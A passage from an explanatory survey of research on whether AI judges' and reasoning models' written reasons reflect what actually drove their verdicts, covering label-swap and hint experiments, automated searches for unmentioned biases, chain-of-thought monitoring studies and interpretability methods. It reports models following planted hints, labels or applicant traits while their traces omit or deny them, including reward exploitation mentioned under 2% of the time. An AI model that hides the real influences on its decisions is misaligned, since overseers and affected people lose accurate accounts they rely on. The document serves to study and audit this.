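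Part of that improvement comes from ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared a tie on 82 to 94% of the pairs, so they had few preferences to reverse. They declared ties almost as often with labels. Ties were usually the right answer here, but a system that has to send one reply would still need a tie-break. Three of the five judges also changed more verdicts after the labels were revealed than they had preferences to begin with, so some of their ties must have turned into preferences.

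The direct-verdict results are harder to interpret. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1.

| Direct-verdict judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The judges chose summary 1 most of the time under both sets of labels, whereas judges that simply favoured the language-model label would have moved to summary 2 when the labels were flipped. Perhaps any label pushed them towards the first summary, although Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order. A mistake in attaching the labels would also fit the figures. In a separate check with two identical texts under different labels, the judges declared a tie at least 97% of the time. The experiment shows that labels disrupt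 these small judges' verdicts, but not that the judges were following the labels' content.

One measure of the explanations is also hard to accept. Tapwal and colleagues report that even when the verdict stayed the same, explanations changed under labels by an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that requires a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower between the two explanations, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same pair of summaries.

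The evidence-first protocol still looks worth trying with a current judge, because an auditor can check whether the quotations appear in the source. But a judge that has seen a label can choose quotations that fit the label, so removing it is safer.

### Searching for influences nobody thought of

A cue-swap test covers only the cues that somebody thinks to swap. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. Their models made yes/no decisions about job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, and wrote out their reasoning. The search has five steps:

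1. Software groups the applications by similarity and takes three from each of ten groups. A language model reads these 30 and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as the applicant's gender or a formal tone.
2. For each feature, another model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the feature more prominent and one that removes it. A further model rejects features whose versions differ in other ways.
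3. The system drops any feature that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of many applications. The system counts the pairs with different decisions and tests whether one version wins significantly more often than the other.
5. For those pairs, it checks how often the model's reasoning cites the feature. If the figure is 30% or less and the effect is significant, it reports an unmentioned influence.

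The fifth step improves on the mention rates in the label studies because it counts mentions only where the decision changed. Under the chosen 30% threshold, an influence can count as "unmentioned" even if it appears in nearly a third of the relevant explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most features were mentioned either often or rarely, so moving the threshold somewhat made little difference.

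The study tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found 52 unmentioned influences. These changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, averaging 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found influences that earlier studies had not looked for. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The models did cite many other influences, such as international experience.

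To check the method, the researchers told a model to favour or reject certain features and either hide this or disclose it. The method caught 85% of the hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the disclosed ones. It can miss an influence that neither a person nor a model suggests. The edited applications are also a weak point, since changing a first name may change more than the applicant's apparent gender.

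Under this threshold, a model also gets credit for mentioning a factor when it brings the factor up only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it might call them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A factor that Grok dismissed could still affect its decisions without appearing in the results, and the false denial would mislead readers about the cause of a decision more than saying nothing would.

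The shop could adapt the search to its judge. A model would suggest features of refund replies, such as exclamation marks or the customer's first name, and the shop would edit replies to add or remove them. It would then compare the tone scores before and after each edit and, where a score changed, read the judge's reasons. This would show which features affect the score, but not how they do so inside the model. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies that question for judges.

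### When a reason is true but incomplete

A judge's written reason can be true even if it leaves out a label that affected the verdict. Decisions usually have several causes, and a brief reason can't list them all. If the judge writes "Reply B apologises warmly", the apology may have helped B win even if a label helped too.

This objection holds for many verdicts. In the invented test, the judge chose the same reply both times in 74 of the 100 pairs, regardless of its label. The label didn't decide those verdicts, and the stated reasons may be good.

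The objection is weaker for the verdicts that changed. Suppose reply 1 is one point better than reply 2 on content, and the senior label is worth two points. With the label, reply 1 wins by three points. If the judge says reply 1 is clearer, that can be a true and sufficient reason, because reply 1 would have won without the label. If the label moves to reply 2, reply 2 wins by one point. The judge might now say reply 2 is more complete, which may be true and may even have earned it some credit. But reply 2 was still worse on content overall and won because of the label, so the judge's reason doesn't tell a customer why the shop sent reply 2 instead of reply 1.

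Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two copies of a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. It rejected the copy that described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the copy that described him as African American, calling the same income strong. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for the minority version, and ethnicity appeared in the reasoning in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision differed.

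The model wrote its reasoning before its decision, so the suspicion of fraud may have led to the rejection. In that case the stated reason is a real cause, but the applicant's ethnicity may have influenced whether the model flagged possible fraud. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled one response per version with some randomness, so the two decisions for this applicant might have differed by chance. The influence of ethnicity is visible only in the results for all applicants together.

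Even a true reason can be poor guidance. The rejected applicant might send proof of income, which would address the stated reason but not any effect of ethnicity. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests explanations of refusals for this problem by checking whether changing the facts they name would reverse the decision.

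## What is known about models' reports of their own reasoning

Researchers have studied how language models explain their answers on other tasks for longer than they have studied how models explain their judgments. Much of this work uses exam questions, because researchers know the right answers and can easily add something that influences the model's answer. Some of the results are more favourable to models than those of the label tests on judges.

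### The hint experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design, a close relative of the cue-swap test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases admit that the hint played a part.

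The third step is an imperfect filter because a model that changes its answer for some other reason will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance, and then there is no use of the hint for its trace to mention.

In 2023, Turpin and co-authors introduced a test of whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a bias planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the options in the prompt's example questions were reordered so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The traces never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

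In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and co-authors altered the reasoning trace instead of the prompt. They cut traces short, added mistakes or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite a shortened or faulty trace, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The paraphrases tested whether a trace's exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and co-authors found no sign that such information contributed much to accuracy. How much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably between tasks, as Richard Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*.

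In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's traces did so in about 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

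### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer in the trace depended on the hint. In the second, any trace containing a phrase that pointed to the hint, such as "professor said", counted as acknowledging it, and only the remaining traces went to a panel of three models.

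| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth hint put the target answer first in the list of options. It rarely changed an answer, and it added no text for a trace to mention.)

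The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one measure and the highest by the other, probably because nearly every trace mentioned the professor but only about half treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A person reading a judge's trace also has to distinguish the factors it mentions from those it relies on. No human readers checked either measure, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

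DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the Anthropic study. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. Because the gap is so large, we can learn little about DeepSeek-R1 from either figure without considering the hints used and how acknowledgement was measured.

### The trace and the visible answer

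A reasoning model writes a trace and the answer that the user sees. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

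In about a third of these cases, the answer contained a word that signaled the hint, and in 88% the answer or the trace did. At the extreme, none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such a word, though 93% of its traces did. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1, for which such words appeared in the trace but not the answer in 19.6% and 23.7% of cases, respectively.

The 88% is probably too high as a measure of admission, because the search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. Such chance matches are much less likely in a short answer. The difference between traces and answers still matters for judges. A judge's trace may mention a label that its stated reason omits, and an auditor can't check this if the log keeps only the stated reason.

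### Influences that arrive in files

In these experiments, the hint is next to the question, but a judge may also read material that a program fetches for it, such as a customer's earlier emails. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 15 open-weight models, including the large and recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

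The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's preference, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer it. This evidence appeared in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Among the answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how many traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

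All 15 models recorded that decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came from a tool. Moving the preference from the user's message to a tool lowered the rate by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Among all prompts with a cue, answers that took the user's side without a recorded decision were more common in every model when the preference came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points.

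Some of the answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. The researchers used only scenarios where the model had not taken a side without the cue, but its answers followed the preference in just 43% to 58% of the cued cases, and it had only two sides to choose from. A weaker cue would leave more coincidental matches, which could explain part of the gaps. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the newest closed models.

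### Asking a model for its weights

Hint tests check whether a model mentions an influence without being asked about it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead asked models how heavily they weighted each attribute of an option. A person would want the same information from a judge that combines criteria itself.

The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each shopper, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, and the shopper chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per shopper without showing the models the weights.

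Each model then made 50 new choices for each shopper. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the model was actually using, with logistic regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict a series of either/or choices. GPT-4o had learned the random weights well, since its estimated weights correlated with them at 0.84. The researchers asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices.

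| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense could not have produced the later reports, because a model relying only on what most people like would have done no better than the original model.

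The training on reports also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new shoppers with new kinds of purchase, where the models had to rely on the preferences they already had.

GPT-4o's reported and actual weights share about 29% of their variance (the squared correlation) before the training on reports and 55% after it. Using the reports to predict the actual weights would reduce the typical error by about 16% before the training and about 33% after it, compared with predicting without a report. If the weights followed a bell curve, the reports would put two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time before the training and 77% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

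So the reports contain information, but not enough to explain a close decision. Suppose the shop's judge gives only an overall verdict, and someone asks how it weighted its criteria. Reply B beats reply A only if tone counts more than half as much as completeness. A report as accurate as GPT-4o's would be weak evidence of whether the judge gave tone that much weight.

A judge's reports could be more or less accurate than these figures suggest. The regression estimated five weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation, so the reports may be more accurate than they look. But the random weights ranged widely and could be negative, while a rubric's weights are normally all positive and closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. The options also differed only on the five attributes the researchers asked about, so the reports could not omit other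 influences, such as a filename or padding.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may simply have taught the models to give matching descriptions of themselves. That might not matter to a builder if the reports are accurate, but it affects how far to trust reports about anything other than attribute weights. Checking the reports also requires the regression, which already provides the weights, so reports are most useful when there are too few decisions to estimate the weights.

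Reports about other processes can be wrong. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a table of remembered sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

Training models to answer narrow questions about themselves may be easier than training them to write open-ended explanations. *Would this change your answer?* had mixed results with open-ended explanations, but it also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short function called randomNum returned in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Models can learn to predict such effects,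 and the paper found that the skill carried over to new behaviours, to prompts from another source and to hint questions. It also warns against relying on hint questions alone, because an earlier training method by Hase and Potts gained 35 points on those but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### How well people report their weights

Psychologists have made the same comparison for people, inferring the weights from a person's choices and asking the person to state them. Plunkett and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977) as finding people rather inaccurate at stating their weights, but recent studies by Cash and co-authors and by Morris and co-authors as finding them accurate. The highest correlation they know of is about 0.80 (64% of the variance), from Morris and co-authors in 2025.

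GPT-4o scored 0.74 after training on accurate reports, close to the best result for people, 0.80. Before that training it scored 0.54, well below the human result. But other studies of people found less than 0.80. These figures give some support to Zerilli and colleagues' complaint that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet, at least for factors that the questioner has already named.

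### Incomplete or unfaithful

A trace that omits a hint may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, or it may correctly describe only part of the process. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint tests wrongly count every omission as unfaithfulness. A neural network does many calculations in parallel, and any readable text must leave most of them out.

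To show that such traces still matter, they took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one, so the models had often been using the trace. They also separated two routes by which a hint can act:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

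Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question, and x_h is the question with the hint. The trace c comes from a run without the hint, and c_h comes from a run with the hint but doesn't mention it. The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping c, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping c_h. With a professor's hint, the average indirect effect across questions was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the hint had changed the answer by changing the trace.

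This is good evidence that the traces influenced the model's answers, but it doesn't make them good explanations. A reader sees arguments for option C, and those arguments did move the model towards C, but the reader doesn't learn that the professor's opinion produced them. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes as it reasons while the reasoning stays plausible, so a reader looking for logical gaps may find none. The suspicion of fraud in the janitor's loan application may have arisen in the same way.

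Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. They sampled many traces per question and found that, for Gemma 3 4B with a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They conclude that the models often leave the hint out for lack of room. But 16 traces would produce a mention about 90% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and an auditor usually has one trace per decision. Also, only 36% of the mentions counted by their language model were real, and more samples give it more chances to count a false one. Zaman and Srivastava confirmed the three-dots result on traces that contained none of the hint's words, but that check doesn't cover the repeated samples.

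Barez and colleagues agree that a trace need not report every calculation, but they ask that it include all the causally important factors. A hint that reverses the answer is surely one of them. A trace that omits such a hint, or a label that changed a judge's verdict, may be true, but it can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

They also used GPT-4o to check how often researchers rely on traces as explanations, by classifying excerpts from 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces. A method or safety argument depended on the trace reflecting the model's computation in 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

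### When the model needs the trace

A model can take in a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason to expect the opinion to appear in the trace. The evaluation organisation METR suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad and checking what it contains when the model needs it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that took some work to decode. One clue was a note in a software log that set the answer to the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

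In 21,272 runs where the model needed the trace to decode the clue, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the clue. Traces often failed a stricter test, which required the model to state that it was using a clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented trace in which the model claims to have seen part of the calculation in a dream. The trace shows all the working, so it passes the looser test, but its account of where the working came from is false. Such a trace could be enough for someone monitoring a model for cheating, but not for someone who wants to know why the model made a decision.

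METR also had another model, o3, read the problem, the trace and the answer without seeing the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well on clues so easy that the tested model needed no trace, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without working. A tone score of 5 doesn't, so it would be harder for a monitor to detect that a label had produced it. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

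A trace can be necessary and still leave out an important influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. Then they removed one fact at a time, sampled a thousand or more traces, and compared how often the diagnosis was right:

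$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% without it, R is 20%, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. In the experiments, R averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never gave either as a reason. Sex may be a proper consideration in thyroid disease, but a doctor who read the trace would not have known that it influenced the diagnosis.

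These results are consistent with METR's. METR's models needed the trace to decode the clue itself, while Qwen3-8B needed it for the diagnosis as a whole and could take account of the patient's sex in the process. When Bürger and colleagues added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer, the fact had 7% (sex) and 14% (thyroxine) of its full effect. Most of the influence had therefore worked through the earlier reasoning, without appearing there as a reason. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, so the newest large models may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when an influence takes many consecutive steps to process.

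This suggests that the trace from the shop's judge is more trustworthy on some criteria than on others. To score accuracy, the judge may have to compare the dates in a reply with the refund policy. If it can't do that without writing, the comparison will probably appear in the trace. A preference for short replies requires no step-by-step reasoning, and it could lower a long reply's tone score by making the judge more likely to notice the reply's faults. Every fault listed in the trace could then be real, but length would still not appear there as a reason for the score.

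## Looking inside the scoring model

Suppose the shop suspects that its judge gives long replies lower scores. Editing replies can show whether length affects the score. Someone who has the judge's weights (the learned numbers that define the model) can also examine what the network computes to produce that score.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per word part in each layer. A program can record these numbers while the judge processes a reply, and can change them before the next layer runs. Nobody can interpret these numbers just by looking at them, so researchers look for patterns in them and test what effect those patterns have.

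### Reading, steering and tracing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. To build one for length, the shop would run its judge on a few hundred replies, record the activations just before each score, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates long replies from short ones. If the probe works on new replies, the activations contain information about length, but the judge may not use that information to set the score.

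Steering tests for influence. The researcher picks a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers, and adds it at one layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength, with a negative α subtracting the direction. The remaining layers then run as usual. If adding a "long reply" direction to the activations for a short reply lowers its tone score, that direction can affect the score. A large enough change in any direction will disturb the output, so the researcher also has to test random directions of the same size. Even then, steering doesn't show that the judge normally uses the direction, because the change may create activations that no real reply would produce.

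Researchers use tracing to find the parts of the network that carry an effect. In patching, the researcher runs the judge on two versions of an input, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the score changes. In ablation, the researcher switches a component off instead, for example by setting its output to zero. If the score changes, the component carries some of the effect for that input. If the score stays the same, the component may still matter, because another part of the network may do the same job. Testing every connection this way is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with a faster calculation called attribution, though the estimates can be wrong.

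Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example of why finding an active pattern isn't enough to explain a model's answer. When a model answered the question "What is the color of grass?", two patterns linked to the word "green" were active, and the usual descriptions did not distinguish them. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second pattern mattered only when the question asked for the hex value of green, the code for the colour in web pages, where suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

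The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of look-alike patterns and asked which one in each group would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.45 with the usual descriptions and 0.36 when they also told it which other patterns each one fed into. So finding a pattern labelled "length" in the shop's judge would be little evidence that length affected the score.

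In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims: a probe can decode some information from a judge's activations, changing the activations changes the verdict, and the judge used that information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two for the judges they studied but don't claim the third, which is necessary to explain the verdict.

### Moving a biased score in both directions

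*Inside the Unfair Judge* applies probes and steering to judges. It tests seven judges with seven kinds of cue, such as a claim that GPT-2 wrote the answer or that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score by about 0.4 to 0.9 points on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers then looked inside three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

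They found a direction for a cue by comparing the activations for the same answer with and without it, using only pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They estimated the direction in six ways. Some methods took the typical difference between the two sets of activations, and others used the boundary that best separated them. The two approaches gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and close to 0 means unrelated. The directions were therefore far more similar than chance would produce, but not identical.

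The researchers steered the judges with the directions for three unfavourable cues. Adding a direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered the answer's score, much as the cue would have. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back to near its original level. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The judges still produced valid scores at least 93% of the time, so steering wasn't simply breaking them.

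These directions might represent little more than "low score", whatever the reason for it, because they come from pairs with different scores and the last layers of a judge have to represent the score it is about to write. This concern seems most serious for the cue about other reviewers, where the researchers steered at layer 31, almost at the end of the network. As a check, they also steered with the direction for a different cue. This had 40% to 50% of the effect of the right direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. The directions therefore can't all be one general "low score" direction, though such a direction may account for part of the effect.

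The paper claims only that the directions are sufficient to move scores. It doesn't claim that the judge normally uses them or that nothing else can move scores, and it identifies patching along specific paths as the way to find out.

The directions also helped predict which scores would drop by at least one point. The researchers measured how far each answer's activations lay along them, fitted a simple linear formula to these measurements on six benchmarks, and tested it on three others. Its AUC on those three was 0.82, meaning that it correctly ranked a pair of one degraded and one fair score 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63, but it had no training examples for the task, so some of the gap may come from training rather than from access to the activations.

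A more complex predictor did better on familiar benchmarks (0.93) and worse on new ones (0.75). This is a reason to test any such tool on material unlike its training data, such as the shop's refund replies.

Detecting whether a cue was present was much easier. A classifier could do it from the judge's activations with an AUC of about 0.97, even when the score had not changed. Nearly every cue was detectable in the activations, but only some affected the score. An auditor who found traces of an author's name there would therefore still have to show that the name affected the score.

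### The same judgment in different formats

The label "tone: 5" also depends on how the builder told the judge to answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the answers don't flatly contradict each other, but a person who saw only the "No" would form a different idea of the model's judgment.

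To find out where such differences arise, Feldhus and colleagues traced five open models on five tasks: grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and preferences between chatbot answers. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts of equal length that should receive different ratings.
2. For every connection between components, they estimated how much it contributed to the difference in the expected rating. The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.
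3. They ran the model on one prompt of the pair, restored the activity from the other prompt along the highest-ranked connections only, and measured how much of the difference came back.
4. They repeated the tracing with a prompt that asked for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a rating, and compared the two sets of connections.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost none. The connections for ratings and for categories overlapped in the middle and later layers, an overlap that Feldhus and colleagues call the latent evaluator. Nearer the output, the models used separate parts for the two formats. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar judgments, for example, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only categories.

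They conclude that the model forms one judgment and that the format-specific parts then translate it, often badly. Some of this follows from the method, since any two overlapping sets divide into a shared part and two separate ones. The stronger evidence is that the models lost their ability to rate when the shared part was switched off. In four of the five models, scores on knowledge tests fell no more than they did after removing a random set of components of the same size, and often fell much less.

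The shared part is also used for tasks other than judging. Removing it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals. For Gemma-3-12B, the traced connections also recovered almost none of the difference on preferences between chatbot answers, the task most like choosing among candidates. Judging and formatting therefore seem to be neatly separated only in some models.

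Even so, the format can change a result while the criterion, the reply and the model stay the same. Some of this is unavoidable, because a yes/no verdict needs a cutoff, and if the shop's tone criterion doesn't define one, the model supplies it. The shop might find that its judge gives a reply 3 out of 5 for tone but fails it when asked for a yes/no verdict. The criterion is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. An account of the choice therefore has to include the output format, and a person who sees "failed on tone" should know that a rating might have looked better.

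### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge's activations can also contain information that would have led to a better verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the verdicts of 50 open models with probes of their activations, treating human preferences as the right answers. Their most striking results come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set in which the answer that looks better is worse. The table gives averages over the 50 judges.

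| Method of choosing between two answers | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 84.6% |
| The same probe with surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe beats the verdict by 39 points but a rule based only on length by just 5. Much of its success could come from learning that the shorter answer usually wins on this test. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. The probe still scored 68.6%, which is good evidence that the activations contain something relevant to quality that these features don't capture.

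It is less clear that the verdict "lost" this information. A probe learns from human labels which parts of the activations to use and how to weigh them. The judge's activations may encode that an answer ignored part of the question, even if this did not decide the verdict, and the probe may have learned from the labels to treat it as decisive. In that case, the probe appears to recover a better preference that the judge never had.

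The probe's advantage also varied a good deal across the eight sets of paired answers. On average, the probe agreed with people 72.1% of the time, while the order-averaged verdict agreed with them 62.5% of the time. But on one set of conversations, hh-rlhf, the probe did slightly worse (55.5% against 58.2%). The probe's gain over a judge's raw verdict tended to be larger on sets where length alone was a better predictor of the human label (rank correlation 0.90).

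On two further tasks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the activations gave no advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to the absence of a second answer whose length or position could sway the judge. The shop also scores its replies one at a time, so these results give it little reason to expect a better tone score from its judge's activations.

They also patched 41 of the judges, changing their activations during a run. In the median judge, a patch could first reverse the verdict 58% of the way through the layers. When they applied the model's own final step to earlier layers, the verdict became readable only at 91%. An auditor could therefore find no sign of a verdict in the middle layers even though activity there already determined it. How early a patch could reverse the verdict also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on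 the verdict. This supports treating what a probe can read and what changes the verdict as separate questions.

In the same experiments, a common attribution method's estimates of which components mattered had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects the researchers measured directly. A diagram of "important" components therefore deserves little trust unless researchers have tested the estimated connections by intervening on them, as in the third step of Feldhus and colleagues' procedure.

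### Turning activations into text

None of these methods gives a complete account of how a judge arrives at a score of 5. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such accounts for years by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

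Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, the network's basic units, even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but Cammarata thinks they misread the early evidence. A companion Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. If these findings hold up, tracing should become easier, though an auditor would still have to work out which of a judge's many neurons produced a particular score.

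Lindsey thinks translating activations into ordinary language is more tractable at present. It may also be increasingly necessary, because written reasoning is becoming less informative in some new models. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

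Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such translator, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a short text describing a list of activations. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the original list from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. Texts with nothing specific about the activations don't help the reconstructor, so they tend to disappear.

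The technical paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measures the round trip as the fraction of variance explained:

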